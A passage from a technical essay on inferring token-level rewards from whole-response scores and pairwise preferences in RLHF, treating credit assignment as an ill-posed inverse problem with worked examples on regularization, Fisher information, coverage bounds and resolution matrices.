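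*The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) assumes that blurred images satisfy the Picard condition. For token rewards, the condition would mean that tokens that usually appear together deserve similar credit. That may hold for the words of a stock phrase but fail for a "not" in the middle of one. Nobody appears to have used Picard plots to check token rewards, so we don't know how often the condition holds.

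The number of recoverable patterns also depends on how fast the singular values fall. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) calls a problem moderately ill-posed if they fall no faster than a power of i and exponentially ill-posed if they fall at least exponentially. If the true components are all about the same size, a tenfold reduction in noise makes ten times as many patterns recoverable when σᵢ is proportional to 1/i, but adds only two or three when σᵢ is proportional to e⁻ⁱ.

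### Two features that rise and fall together

Suppose a judge likes citations and doesn't care about quotation marks. Let x₁ be the difference between two responses in the number of tokens that open a citation, and x₂ the difference in the number that open a quotation. Scale both to have mean 0 and variance 1. Responses that quote a source nearly always cite it, so let the correlation be 0.99. The covariance matrix is then

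| | Citations | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 0.99 |
| Quotation marks | 0.99 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1.99 for the pattern (1, 1), in which both weights rise together, and 0.01 for the pattern (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls. With n comparisons, the squared singular values of X are about 1.99n and 0.01n. In a linear approximation, where each comparison measures the gap in returns with noise variance s², the results are

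variance of the sum of the two weights = 2s² / 1.99n ≈ 1.005 s²/n

variance of their difference = 2s² / 0.01n = 200 s²/n.

The standard error of the difference is therefore about 14 times that of the sum. The data show clearly that quoting and citing sources together raises the score, but they provide very little evidence about which of the two the judge is rewarding.

Splitting the score more finely amplifies its noise here, as Chen and colleagues warned it could. A single reward for "quotes and cites a source" would be accurate, but separate rewards for quoting and citing would not. Nikulkov similarly suggests summing token-level changes over sentences or steps to improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

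### The noise in a single choice

A rater who picks one of two responses doesn't report a gap, so we need a value of s² for a choice. Fisher information measures how much the data reveal about a parameter, and its inverse approximates the variance of the best estimate in a large sample. For Bradley–Terry models with linear features, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information as

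Σ p(1 − p) xxᵀ,

where x is the feature difference for a pair, p the chance that the first response wins, and the sum runs over all comparisons. Each choice therefore acts like a measured gap with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)). That is 4 for an evenly matched pair, 21 when one response wins 95 percent of the time, and 101 when it wins 99 percent of the time. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

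With 1,000 evenly matched comparisons in the citation example, the standard error is 0.06 for the sum of the weights and 0.89 for their difference. If the true weights are (1, 0), estimates as different as (1.45, −0.45) and (0.55, 0.45) are each only one standard error from the truth.

Careless answers make pairs with a large gap even less informative. At a gap of 5, the better response should win 99.3 percent of the time. If the judge answers one comparison in ten at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, each choice provides about a tenth as much information about the gap. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) instead models inattention by multiplying the gap by a factor β before applying the logistic function. The information in one label is then at most β²/4, so halving β quarters that maximum. When β is also unknown, repeating the same comparison can't distinguish a small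 gap from an inattentive judge.

Comparing evenly matched responses gives the most information about the reward gap, but a trainer wants the weights, and larger feature differences make those easier to measure. With a single feature, doubling the difference in counts quadruples xxᵀ but also makes the pair more lopsided, which lowers the variance of the outcome. The product of xxᵀ and this variance is largest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time, and falls steeply at larger gaps.

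In the citation example, the most useful extra pairs would have more citations in one response and more quotation marks in the other. Shen and colleagues select pairs by maximizing the determinant of the information matrix, which favors pairs that add information in weak directions. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models. This rule and another from classical experimental design worked best.

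The p(1 − p) factor matters more as the judged text gets longer, because returns can differ more. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that yes-or-no feedback on long segments can carry an exponential penalty that noisy totals avoid. This extends a result that *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) proved for small sets of states.

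### Blurred windows and whole responses

Deconvolution means undoing a sliding weighted sum, such as the blur from a lens that spreads each point of light over its neighbors. Token rewards would pose a literal deconvolution problem if a judge scored every window of four consecutive tokens by adding up their rewards:

y_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + r_{t+3}.

Adding the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, … to the rewards changes no score, because every four-token window contains two of each. The same is true of +1, +1, −1, −1, repeated, and of any other pattern that repeats every four tokens and sums to zero over each repeat. These patterns form a three-dimensional null space, however long the response is.

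Subtracting neighboring scores gives y_{t+1} − y_t = r_{t+4} − r_t, the difference between the rewards of two tokens four places apart. If the judge also scored the first token, the first two and the first three, we could start from those scores and work out every reward, but the errors would accumulate. Getting from the first token to the 401st takes 100 steps of four tokens, each adding variance 2s², so the error in the 401st reward is about 14 times the error in a single score.

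The Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, turns the sliding sum into a multiplication at each frequency, so recovering the original signal requires division. Hansen shows this with a speech signal passed through a filter that weakens high frequencies. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so dividing by the filter greatly amplifies the high-frequency noise.

A whole-response score corresponds to one window as long as the text, so there are no neighboring scores to subtract. For a single response of T tokens, X is one row of T ones. Its only nonzero singular value is √T, which corresponds to the pattern that gives every token the same reward. With 500 tokens, the four-token windows leave 3 dimensions undetermined, and the single total leaves 499.

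The analogy with blurring also fails in a more basic way, because blurring keeps the broad outline, which a restoration method can use as a guide, while a total doesn't even show whether the reward came from the first half of the response or the second. Other responses help only through the features they share. The weak patterns are then groups of features whose counts move together, wherever they occur in the text, so rapid alternation from one token to the next has no special role. The strongest pattern in a table of raw token counts is probably length, because longer responses contain more of nearly every common token.

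### A ridge estimator for response totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that sees only the total reward of each run and the list of state–action pairs it visited. Let D be a table with a row for each run, counting how often each pair occurred, and let V hold the totals. Their estimator is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV.

It minimizes the squared misfit to the totals plus λ times the sum of the squared rewards. Statisticians call this ridge regression. In inverse problems it is Tikhonov regularization, the most common remedy for an unstable inverse. The penalty multiplies each component of the least-squares solution by

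σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ).

Patterns with σᵢ² far above λ stay almost unchanged, those with σᵢ² = λ shrink by half, and those with σᵢ² far below λ shrink nearly to zero.

The method suits tasks in which the agent revisits the same states many times. Few prefixes recur in language-model data, so a trainer would replace the columns of D with shared features, which leaves the formula unchanged.

In the citation example, take n = 1,000, λ = 10 and true weights (1, 0). The squared singular values are 1,990 and 10, so the penalty keeps 99.5 percent of the first pattern and half of the second. The true weights are the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). On average, the estimate is therefore

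0.995 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5, −0.5) ≈ (0.75, 0.25).

The penalty gives quotation marks a quarter of the credit, although they don't affect the judge's preferences. It also halves the standard error of the difference between the weights, from 0.89 to 0.45 for evenly matched choices. With the bias included, the typical error in the difference falls from 0.89 to 0.67. The penalty improves accuracy here because the choices are so noisy. If s² were below about 1.7, the same penalty would make the estimated difference less accurate.

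With 10,000 comparisons, the average estimate would be about (0.95, 0.05), because the data outweigh the penalty in both directions. In a null-space direction, σᵢ is zero, so no amount of data outweighs the penalty.

Such estimators can satisfy their proven accuracy bounds and still make serious mistakes in assigning credit. Efroni and colleagues bound the error in a norm weighted by DᵀD + λI. In a direction about which the data contain no information, the weight is just λ, and the bound rules out no errors because it allows one as large as the largest possible reward vector.

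Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a similar bound for preferences, with the error weighted by the covariance of the feature differences. Suppose a model assigns the weights (0.5, 0.5) in the citation example. Its squared error in the weights is 0.5, but only 0.005 in the data-weighted norm. An error of the same size in the sum of the weights would count 199 times as much in that norm.

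### Truncation, sparsity and total variation

The ridge penalty favors small, evenly shared rewards. Other penalties reflect different guesses about how judges distribute credit. The table shows the results of applying four of them to the citation example and the two-step proof. The citation example uses 1,000 noise-free comparisons and true weights (1, 0), and the proof is fitted exactly. The last column gives the reward for a correct first step, which the grader's scores do not determine.

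| Penalty | What it favors | Citation example | Correct first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | Small rewards | (0.75, 0.25) | 1/3 |
| Truncation | Only the strong patterns | (0.5, 0.5) | 1/3 |
| Sparsity | Few nonzero rewards | Close to (1, 0) | 0 |
| Total variation | Few changes between neighbors | Not applicable | Anything from 0 to 1/2 |

**Truncation** keeps the patterns with the largest singular values and discards the rest. In the citation example, it discards the difference between the weights, so it always splits the credit equally between the two features. The tree has no small nonzero singular values, so truncation removes only the null space there and gives the same answer as a ridge penalty approaching zero. Hansen advises choosing the cutoff where the measured coefficients level off, because the singular values alone don't show where noise starts to dominate.

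Sparsity penalties add up the absolute values of the rewards, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. They suit a judge who reacts to a few decisive tokens. In the citation example, the penalty favors the right answer because the judge cares about only one feature. If the true weights were (0.5, 0.5), a strong enough sparsity penalty would give one feature all the weight in about a quarter of datasets of 1,000 evenly matched choices, because of sampling noise.

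Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, tested this penalty on reward models. When they trained only the last layer of a model with one billion parameters, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out preferences by at least 3 percent and kept between 4 and 8 percent of the 2,048 weights. When they trained the whole model, the gain was 0.9 percent. The weights apply to features of the complete response, so the result supports sparse reward models but does not show that only a few tokens matter.

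Their faster error rate also requires that sparse combinations of features be clearly detectable in the data. For two standardized features, this means the correlation cannot exceed 0.5, and in our example it is 0.99.

*SparsePO* (2024) applies the idea directly to tokens. It learns a mask that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 in preference training, on the grounds that not all tokens are needed to infer a preference.

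**Total variation** is the sum of the absolute changes in reward from one token to the next. Penalizing it favors long stretches of equal reward separated by a few jumps, which fits a judge who credits whole sentences. It works poorly when a single token is bad, such as a misplaced "not", because it spreads the blame over the surrounding words. A loss of 1 point on one token in mid-response adds 2 to the total variation, but the same loss spread evenly over 20 neighboring tokens adds only 0.1.

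Squaring the changes in reward between tokens penalizes large jumps more heavily and gives smoother rewards. Nikulkov's smoothness penalty instead applies to squared changes in the prefix score. Each of those changes is a token's reward, so this resembles the ridge penalty on token rewards.

The resemblance depends on how training handles the gradient. Minimizing all the squared changes jointly sets each prefix score halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Nikulkov instead treats the later score as fixed when adjusting the earlier one, which moves each score toward the expected final result. The two methods therefore produce different token rewards from the same penalty.

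The strength of a penalty can also vary along a response. *Se-DPO* (2026) calculates implicit rewards from how much preference training has changed each token's log-probability. These rewards vary more where the model is less certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.86), which suggests trusting them less at those positions. However, a token reward with low variance can still be biased.

### Setting the strength of a penalty

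The discrepancy principle selects the strongest penalty whose solution still fits the data to within the estimated noise level, because a closer fit would reproduce errors in the data.

For preferences, the natural measure of fit is the log-loss, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices. If every labeler picks the better response 84 percent of the time, as the InstructGPT agreement rate implies under the earlier simplification, even the true rewards have a log-loss of about 0.44. A training loss far below that would suggest that the model is fitting noise. The threshold is sensitive to the estimated 84 percent, and would rise to 0.50 at 80 percent.

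The L-curve method chooses a penalty strength without an estimate of the noise. It plots the size of the solution against its misfit, both on logarithmic scales, for many penalty strengths, and picks the strength at the corner of the curve. Weakening the penalty from there makes the solution much larger but improves the fit only a little, while strengthening it worsens the fit and hardly shrinks the solution.

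Cross-validation fits the rewards to some of the judgments and selects the regularization strength whose fitted rewards best predict the others. A widely used variant, generalized cross-validation, approximates this without repeated fitting.

Hansen uses a test problem with a known solution to compare three ways of choosing the penalty strength. The discrepancy principle always smoothed too much when given the exact size of the noise. When given only an estimate, it could smooth too much or too little, sometimes badly. Generalized cross-validation came closest on average but occasionally chose far too weak a penalty, especially when the noise was correlated. The L-curve always smoothed somewhat too much but never failed badly.

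Errors in preference data are likely to be correlated, because one labeler may judge hundreds of pairs and favor long answers in all of them. Holding out all of a labeler's judgments together would reduce this problem, but it can't remove a bias that every labeler shares. These methods don't seem to have been compared on token rewards, so Hansen's ranking may not hold there.

Yao and colleagues' theory sets the strength of the sparsity penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. A search over strengths on synthetic data agreed with this scaling.

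### Why held-out accuracy can't choose among equivalent rewards

Cross-validation measures prediction error, the gap between predicted and true returns. Null-space changes to the rewards don't affect returns, so rewards that differ only in this way have exactly the same held-out accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't help distinguish them.

A trainer could use cross-validation to choose the strength of a ridge penalty, but any positive strength removes the null-space component completely.

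The penalty determines the null-space component of the estimate, which the judgments don't constrain. Some penalties measure distance from a chosen set of starting rewards rather than from zero, and the estimate then keeps the null-space component of those rewards unchanged. If a trainer took the starting rewards from another language model, that model's assignment of credit to tokens would reappear in the result and look as if the human judgments had confirmed it.

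Accuracy is almost as uninformative when a singular value is small but not zero. Suppose a model of the citation example gives all the credit to the wrong feature, with weights (0, 1). If the count differences are normally distributed, the model ranks 95.5 percent of pairs the same way as the true weights, and most of the remaining pairs are nearly tied. Its accuracy is about 67 percent, only about 0.2 percentage points below that of the true weights. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take roughly 45,000 held-out pairs.

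Nikulkov's experiments show the same insensitivity in real reward models. With models built on the eight-billion-parameter language model Qwen3 8B, the standard reward model reached 90.3 percent accuracy on held-out preferences and the one trained with extra penalties reached 90.4 percent, a difference of about eight pairs in a test set of about 8,000. Yet the standard model's score typically changed by about 2.1 from one token to the next, while the penalized model's changed by about 0.5. Preference accuracy therefore gives a trainer effectively no basis for choosing between the two models' token rewards.

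## Bounds on the number of judgments needed

A trainer can often find a good policy without recovering the judge's token rewards. A policy's value is the average return of the responses it generates, so any token rewards that predict returns correctly also rank policies correctly, however they divide each return among the tokens. With limited data, the predictions must be accurate on the new policy's responses, which the old policy may rarely have generated. The number of judgments needed depends mostly on coverage, meaning how well the old policy's responses represent the new policy's.

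### From totals to a policy

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a bound for tasks of H steps with returns between 0 and 1. Their method starts with a fixed set of scored runs and a list of M candidate reward functions. On half of the runs, it picks the candidate whose summed rewards come closest to the recorded totals, by least squares. It then uses that candidate to fill in a reward for every step of the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. (The ridge estimator of Efroni and colleagues fits the same kind of totals, but with a penalty instead of a list.)

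With probability at least 1 − δ, the value that the fitted rewards give to a policy differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n),

where n is the number of scored runs and C measures coverage. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and doubling H takes eight times as many. The bound applies to the policy's total value and promises nothing about the reward of any single step.

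The list of M candidate reward functions has to include the judge's true one, and it can't be too long. The tree of ten-token responses with a two-token vocabulary has 2,046 edges. If each edge can have either of two rewards, there are 2^2046 candidates, so log M is about 1,418, which is more than the 1,024 possible responses. The list stays short if the edges' rewards depend on features they share.

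Coverage can be measured over complete runs or single decisions. The trajectory coefficient is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability of producing a run to the old policy's. The state–action coefficient is the largest such ratio for reaching a given state and taking a given action there. The state–action coefficient is never larger than the trajectory coefficient, because the ratio for a decision is a weighted average of the ratios for the runs that include it.

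The two coefficients can differ enormously. Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and the state records only how many it has made. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always follows one fixed sequence. The new policy makes each choice in that sequence twice as likely, so the state–action coefficient is 2. It makes the whole sequence 2^20 times as likely, so the coefficient for whole sequences is 1,048,576. In the bound of Jia and colleagues, C is the state–action coefficient.

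To guarantee the quality of a learned policy, this method needs good coverage of every policy it might return. A more cautious version keeps all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. This version needs good coverage of only the optimal policy.

### Why canceling errors can be harmless

A close fit to the totals could hide large errors that cancel, such as +0.5 at one step and −0.5 at a later one. A new policy might then take the first step without the second. The main lemma of Jia and colleagues, the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma, limits this danger. If f is the error in the fitted rewards, summed over a run, then up to logarithmic factors

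average of f² under the new policy ≤ constant × H³ × C × average of f² in the data.

The proof uses the Markov property, which means that, given the current state, what happens next doesn't depend on the earlier steps. Suppose actions x and y lead to the same state and are equally common in the data, and the fitted reward is 0.5 too high for x and 0.5 too low for y. Later errors have the same distribution after either action, so they can't offset both. The totals then have a mean squared error of at least 0.25, which is detectable with enough data. An error of +0.5 on both actions can go undetected if every continuation has an error of −0.5, but then the errors also cancel for any policy that passes through the state.

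In general, if the learned rewards fit the totals closely, the error accumulated before a frequently visited state s must be close to a single number Φ(s), and the error after it must be close to −Φ(s). These errors are approximately potential shaping, which doesn't change how policies rank. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often as they appear there.

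### Text has no shared states

If the state is the whole prefix, the last state and the last token determine the response. The state–action coefficient is then at least as large as the trajectory coefficient, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the example of 20 choices, recording the choices themselves in the state raises C from 2 to 1,048,576.

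The argument about x and y also no longer holds, because texts that begin with x and texts that begin with y never reach the same prefix. Later token rewards can therefore offset each error separately. The offset is reliable only on continuations that the data include.

The comparison with step rewards still holds. A learner who saw a reward after every token would still, in the worst case, need data on the final token in its full context, so the same C applies to both kinds of feedback. Using whole-response scores instead multiplies the data needed by at most some power of H. But coverage can avoid growing exponentially only if different responses share states.

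For ordinary text, C can grow quickly with length. If a new policy makes every token of a 500-token response 1 percent more likely, the response becomes about 145 times as likely. If the increase is 5 percent per token, the factor is about 39 billion.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this growth. The ideal policy under that penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the return and β is the strength of the penalty. If returns span a range V, a response of any length becomes at most exp(V/β) times as likely. With V = 5, that limit is about 148 for β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.1. The DPO theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes a limit of this kind for every policy it considers.

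Agents may have shared states, since different sequences of edits can produce the same files. The lemma would apply only if the judge valued later steps the same way whichever edits came before, and the model chose its next step from the files alone. Language models read their whole history, so the lemma would apply only approximately at best. This part of the theory has not been tested on language models.

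When the judgments are preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the error bound grows by a further factor of V·exp(2V), so the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of V²·exp(4V). Jia and colleagues regard exponential growth in V as inherent to the model, but their exponent looks pessimistic. A comparison with a gap of 5 has a noise variance of about 150 by the earlier Fisher-information calculation, while V²·exp(4V) is about 12 billion at V = 5.

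### Advantages work as step rewards, but Q-values can fail

A trainer can sample many continuations from each step with a reference policy instead of fitting rewards to response totals. An action's Q-value is the average return after taking it, and its advantage is its Q-value minus the policy's average return from the same state.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any reference policy, even a poor one, can serve as step rewards. The expected sum of these advantages under a new policy equals the new policy's value minus the reference policy's value, which is constant. For text generation, this is potential shaping with Φ(s) equal to the reference policy's expected return from s.

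Q-values can lead to the wrong policy, as in this two-step problem. The opening earns no reward. The final step earns 1 or 0 after opening b, and 2/3 or 1/2 after opening c. The reference policy opens with b and always takes the worse final option. The table gives the sums for each opening followed by its better final option.

| Opening | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
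| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained to maximize the sum of Q-values starts with c and loses 1/3, because each Q-value includes the expected reward of later steps and adding them counts that reward more than once. At a single prefix, Q-values and advantages rank the next tokens identically, and the choice between them matters only when training adds scores along a response. Methods that score a reasoning step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer estimate a Q-value.

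The trainer must also maximize the sum of advantages, not each one separately. Opening c has an immediate advantage of 1/2, compared with 0 for opening b, because the reference policy continues poorly after b.

When the advantages are estimated, the loss again depends on coverage. If their mean squared error on the data is ε, the proof bounds the resulting loss by 2H√(Cε), plus any loss from imperfect optimization. The coverage coefficient C must hold for every possible policy. On a prefix tree, for each complete response there is a policy that writes it with certainty, so C is at least the number of possible responses.

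### Choosing which responses to judge

A learner that collects new judgments as it goes doesn't depend on the coverage of an old dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind S2T-RLHF, give a guarantee for this case. It depends on coverability, the best coefficient that any fixed choice of data could achieve against all the policies the learner might try. Their algorithm needs about

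C_cov × d × H³ / ε²

runs to come within ε of the best policy, where C_cov is the coverability and d the complexity of the candidate functions. Returns again lie between 0 and 1. If the learner might try every policy on a prefix tree, C_cov equals the number of complete responses.

In each round, the algorithm jointly chooses a reward function and a value function that fit the data so far and predict a high return. For each h from 1 to H, it then follows the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the true functions. It also assumes completeness, meaning that looking one step ahead with any candidate gives a function the learner can represent.

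The method is simpler when each action leads to exactly one next state, as in text. A candidate value function then implies a reward for every token, which is the token's value minus the best value available after it. The learner can fit the sum of these rewards directly to the totals, without a separate reward function or the completeness assumption, but the bound grows as H⁴ instead of H³.

Fitting the reward first and planning afterward can fail permanently. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which the first action doesn't matter and the learner considers only two reward functions.

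| Reward function | First step | Second step, a | Second step, b | Total with a | Total with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both functions predict 0.39 for b. If the fitting step breaks this tie in favor of the rival, the planner chooses b and observes 0.39, which doesn't distinguish the two functions. The planner therefore never tries a, and loses 0.01 in every round. Most of the difference between the two functions is shaping, which moves 0.20 of reward from the first step to the second. The rest is a real difference of 0.02 in the reward for a, which the planner could detect only by trying a.

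Joint optimization avoids the trap because the true function also fits the data and predicts 0.40, so an optimistic learner tries *a*. RLHF teams that refit a reward model on fresh responses also fit first and plan afterward. Random sampling partly protects them from the trap, since a language model occasionally writes responses that its reward model ranks lower.

### When totals hide the useful signal

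Coverage-based bounds can make step rewards and totals look almost equally informative. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem where they are exponentially far apart. The learner chooses a direction a from a large set of unit vectors in d dimensions, and one direction v in the set is secretly the best. The two rewards are

r₁ = [max(a·v − b, 0) + a·v + 1] / 3

r₂ = [1 − a·v] / 3.

The threshold b is high enough that the first term is positive only when a = v. The second reward shows how closely a points toward v, so a learner who sees both rewards can find v in about d²/ε² runs. The two a·v terms cancel in the total, which is 2/3 for every wrong direction and slightly higher for the right one, so a learner who sees only the total has to try the directions one at a time. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and the construction allows roughly 640 million of them at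 d = 100.

The terms that cancel are potential shaping, with Φ = a·v/3 after the first step. In this example, the shaping makes the best policy easy to find, but whole-response judgments remove it completely.

The result doesn't contradict the online guarantee, because C_cov is exponential in d in this problem. With step rewards, the learner can use the linear form of the reward to succeed without coverage. Language models have to generalize to responses they have never seen, so the near-equality of step rewards and whole-response judgments under good coverage is weak evidence that step labels would add little. The construction is a small prefix tree with the direction as its first token, so the separation also applies to text in principle.

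### One score for H steps

Ren and Xie (2026) determine how fast the number of scores must grow with H in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns can be as large as H. Their algorithm fits a reward function and a value function together, and estimates the value of policies cautiously where data are sparse. It needs about H⁴C/ε² scored runs, where C is the state–action coefficient of the optimal policy alone. The proof uses a sharper form of the change-of-measure lemma, from Yuan and colleagues, that bounds the square of the average error with a factor of H instead of H³.

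A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. The hard case is a chain of H steps with two actions each, where one action has a slightly higher reward. The old policy chose between them at random, so C is 2. The judge randomly reports either 0 or H, and its average report equals the true return. The constant in the proof, about one in a million, is too small to give a practical budget, so the bound shows only how the number of judgments grows with H and 1/ε. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes H²/ε².

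Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of H³/ε² for step rewards and conclude that having only one score per run increases the number of runs needed by a factor of H. This compares the worst cases for the two kinds of feedback, which are different problems. On their chain, noisy yes-or-no rewards at every step would require only about H²/ε² runs, so the increase there is a factor of H².

The penalty also depends on how noisy the scores are. For the chain, a least-squares calculation gives roughly H²s²/ε² runs, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. The judge who reports 0 or H has s of about H/2, so the number of runs grows as H⁴. If the noise came from independent errors at each step, s would grow as √H and the number of runs as H³. If s were the same at every length, the number of runs would grow only as H². Measuring how rater noise changes with response length would show which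 rate applies to a real dataset.

The same algorithm works with Bradley–Terry preferences and keeps the H⁴ growth, apart from constants that depend on the comparison model. These constants may grow exponentially with H unless the returns stay within a fixed range, because they must hold for gaps between returns as large as H, and the information in a comparison falls exponentially as the gap grows.

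### When every step must succeed

All these guarantees assume that the judge adds up step rewards. Many judgments instead require every step to be correct, since one invalid step invalidates a proof and one wrong line can make a program fail. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such judgments can be exponentially hard.

Their example is again a chain with two actions per step. One action at each step is right, and a run scores 1 if all H actions are right and 0 otherwise. The two-step proof from the earlier sections is the case H = 2. The old policy chose at random. With n scored runs, any learner's expected loss in the worst case is at least

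¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

For H = 20, bringing this down to 1/8 takes at least 2^18 (262,144) runs. With 2^18 runs, the data have only a 22 percent chance of including a successful one. If someone marked each step as right or wrong, a single run would reveal the whole sequence, because when one action is wrong, the other is right.

The state–action coefficient in this example is only 2, but the trajectory coefficient is 2^H, so good coverage of single decisions doesn't help. Recording the whole prefix in the state would make the outcome additive, since the last token's reward could be 1 after a perfect prefix and 0 otherwise. But it would also raise the state–action coefficient to 2^H.

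A model that is already fairly good needs far fewer judgments. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time, independently, about 12 percent of its runs succeed and the trajectory coefficient of the perfect policy is about 8. It can then learn a good deal from pass-or-fail scores. At 50 percent per step, it would succeed about once in a million runs.

### A coefficient for recovering step rewards

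Ren and Xie also measure how hard it is to recover the step rewards themselves. Their reward process coefficient, κ, compares pairs of candidate reward functions. For each pair r and r′, it divides the average squared difference in step rewards, summed over the steps, by the average squared difference in outcomes. κ is the largest such ratio:

κ = sup Σ_h E[(r_h − r′_h)²] / E[(R − R′)²].

A large κ means that two very different sets of step rewards can produce almost the same outcomes. When outcomes are sums and the candidates form a linear space, κ is 1/σ² for the weakest pattern, with step rewards weighted by how often they occur in the data. A large κ therefore indicates ill-posedness, just as a small singular value does.

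If two candidates differ only by shaping, their outcomes are identical, so the denominator is zero and κ is infinite. The columns with Φ(a) = 0 and Φ(a) = 1 in the table for the two-step proof are such a pair. Under a policy that chooses a and b with equal probability, their numerator is 1, with 0.5 from each step.

κ depends on the list of candidates as well as on the judgments. Suppose each of two vocabulary items has one reward wherever it appears, and the old policy picks between them at random. Then κ is 1. Allow a separate reward for each position, and κ becomes infinite, because credit can move from the first position to the second. A trainer can therefore make recovery look easy by assuming a restrictive form for the rewards, whether or not the judge's rewards have that form.

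Ren and Xie prove that the squared error in the recovered rewards is at most proportional to κ/n. They also show that telling apart two candidates with a finite ratio can require a number of samples proportional to that ratio. When the ratio is infinite because of shaping, no number of samples is enough.

When outcomes are sums, an infinite κ doesn't prevent policy learning. Ren and Xie note that their policy bound then holds as if κ were 1, because the change-of-measure argument requires only accurate totals. When a response succeeds only if every step does, κ is at least H × 2^(H−1), or about 10.5 million for H = 20, and policy learning is also exponentially hard.

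The gap between recovering step rewards and learning a policy depends on the rule that combines step rewards into an outcome. Suppose a run's outcome is its largest step reward, and the last step always earns 1 while earlier steps earn less. Every run then scores 1, so the earlier rewards can't be recovered and κ is infinite. Every policy that the data cover also scores 1, so the learner has nothing to improve. Ren and Xie's example therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a finite-sample guarantee for learning a policy is unavailable under this objective.

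A rule that stops counting after the first reward of zero or below is more troublesome, and it resembles an agent run that ends at a fatal error. A run with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 ends at its third step with a total of 1. A run of ten steps worth 0.1 each also totals 1. A judge who reports only the total gives the same score to the run that failed and the run that made steady progress.

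## Resolution limits and false detail in geophysics and imaging

Very different models of the Earth can predict the same measurements, just as very different agent runs can earn the same total reward. The geophysicists Backus and Gilbert proved in 1967 that if any model of the Earth fits a set of independent whole-planet measurements, such as its mass and the frequencies of its natural vibrations, then an infinite-dimensional set of models fits them too. Geophysicists and medical imagers have since developed ways to distinguish the parts of a reconstruction that the data determine from those the method added. These tools apply to token rewards with little change, provided that judgments are sums of token rewards.

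### The resolution matrix

A linear method estimates the token rewards by multiplying the data by some matrix B. Since y = Ar + e, where e is the noise, the estimate is

r̂ = By = (BA)r + Be.

*On the use of sensitivity tests in seismic tomography* (Rawlinson and Spakman, 2016) derives the same two terms for maps of the Earth's interior. BA is the resolution matrix. If it is the identity matrix, every recovered reward equals the true one apart from noise. Otherwise, each column shows how the true reward at one place spreads across the recovered rewards, and each row shows which true rewards are mixed into one recovered reward.

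In the smallest-norm solution of the two-token example, the rewards after a don't mix with those after b. The table gives the half of the matrix for a, and the half for b is identical.

| Recovered reward | True reward of 1 on a first | On a after a | On b after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a after a | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| b after a | 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

If the true reward is 1 on the opening a, the recovered reward is 2/3 on a and 1/3 on each continuation. If the true reward is 1 on the second token of aa, the recovered reward is 2/3 on that token, 1/3 on the opening and −1/3 on the second token of ab. The negative value cancels the 1/3 that ab receives from the shared opening, which keeps the return of ab at 0.

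The diagonal of the full matrix adds up to 4. This sum, called the trace, is the number of independent quantities that the scores determine about the six unknown rewards. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to all four returns, so using them instead of scores lowers the trace to 3 and spreads the credit further. The opening a then gets 1/3 of its true reward, and each of its continuations gets 1/6 of it. The opening b and its continuations get the same amounts with a minus sign, although their true rewards are zero.

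In long responses the spreading can be extreme. Suppose k scored responses share only their first token, each continues for m more tokens, and only the first token has a true reward. The smallest-norm solution assigns k/(k + m) of that reward to the first token and 1/(k + m) to every later token in each response. With 500-token responses, the first token keeps 0.2 percent of the reward if one response is scored, about 2 percent if ten are, and half if 499 are.

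Penalized fits also have resolution matrices. In the citation example, the ridge fit turned true weights of (1, 0) into about (0.75, 0.25), which is the first column of its resolution matrix.

### Trading sharpness for accuracy

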